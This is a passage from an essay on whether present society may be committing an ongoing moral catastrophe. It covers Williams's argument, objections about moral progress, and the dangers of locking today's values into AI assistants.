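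Williams also argues from the number of ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about animals, abortion, prisons, foreign poverty or our duties to future people. Suppose we are 95% sure about each of 15 such issues, and that they are independent:

0.95¹⁵ = 0.46

If we are 95% confident that we are not catastrophically wrong on each of 15 issues, and the possible errors are independent, there is a 54% chance that we are catastrophically wrong about at least one. The 95% is only an illustration, and at 99% the chance drops to 14%. The chance also depends on how the possible errors are related. At 95% confidence, it would be only 5% if we were either right about all 15 issues or wrong about all of them, and 15 × 5%, or 75%, if no two errors could occur together. Williams notes that some errors do exclude each other, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

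Some critics deny that the past is a guide. A reader's comment on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, an essay defending Williams, suggests that we have better information than slave owners did, so we may at least be wrong about the facts less often. Better information helps correct false beliefs, such as the belief that the victims can't suffer, but it doesn't help when people know about the suffering and think it justified.

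Another objection is that moral change may not be progress. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, considers the complaint that future generations will simply have different values, so their disapproval needn't concern us. A commenter in the discussion of *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* adds that even if values changed at random, recent ones would usually be closer to ours than ancient ones, so history would look like progress to anyone looking back. Karnofsky replies that he calls particular changes progress, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, because he endorses them and wants more like them, and that he doesn't claim today's society is better overall.

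To justify today's consensus by more than the fact that we endorse it, we need to explain why earlier people went wrong where we didn't. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* argues that anyone who claims moral knowledge must give such an explanation. When a child thinks a stick in water is bent, we can explain the mistake by pointing to the water. Saying only that we used our reason doesn't explain why past societies went wrong, because they had reason too.

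The five episodes suggest a partial explanation. Supporters of sterilisation relied on false claims about heredity, and the people they harmed had little chance to object. We can check today's moral views for the same faults. Farm animals can't object to how we treat them, but neither can fetuses or future people, so we can use the check to find questions to examine, but not to answer them.

Williams wants society to speed up moral and scientific inquiry and stay flexible enough to change. He doesn't recommend trying to guard against each possible catastrophe, because avoiding one can lead to another. His example of the inflexibility he warns against is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have abolished slavery.

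Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) replies that if moral uncertainty is that deep, these remedies are dangerous too. Revolutionaries have often led flexible societies into disaster, and people wrote fixed values into constitutions partly to prevent this.

AI makes both dangers worse. If developers train today's majority view into assistants and make it hard to change, they could repeat the mistake of the Corwin Amendment in many countries at once. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, though they add that it isn't obvious what to align it with instead. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, wants "as much moral progress as possible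 before any point of lock-in". But an assistant that readily adopted new moral theories could do great harm if it adopted a bad one.

Williams's argument gives an assistant no reason to hedge about slavery. Like the remark about Wegener, it applies equally to every moral belief, so it doesn't show which ones are mistaken. An assistant can say plainly that slavery is wrong and explain why. On questions such as the treatment of animals, it can help people find the best arguments on each side, including unpopular ones, without presenting a majority's opinion as established fact.

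An assistant should probably also have more freedom to argue for an unusual moral view than to act on one, because people can answer an argument before anyone gets hurt. An assistant that believed Davenport in 1925 would have done less harm by defending sterilisation in a debate than by choosing people to sterilise.
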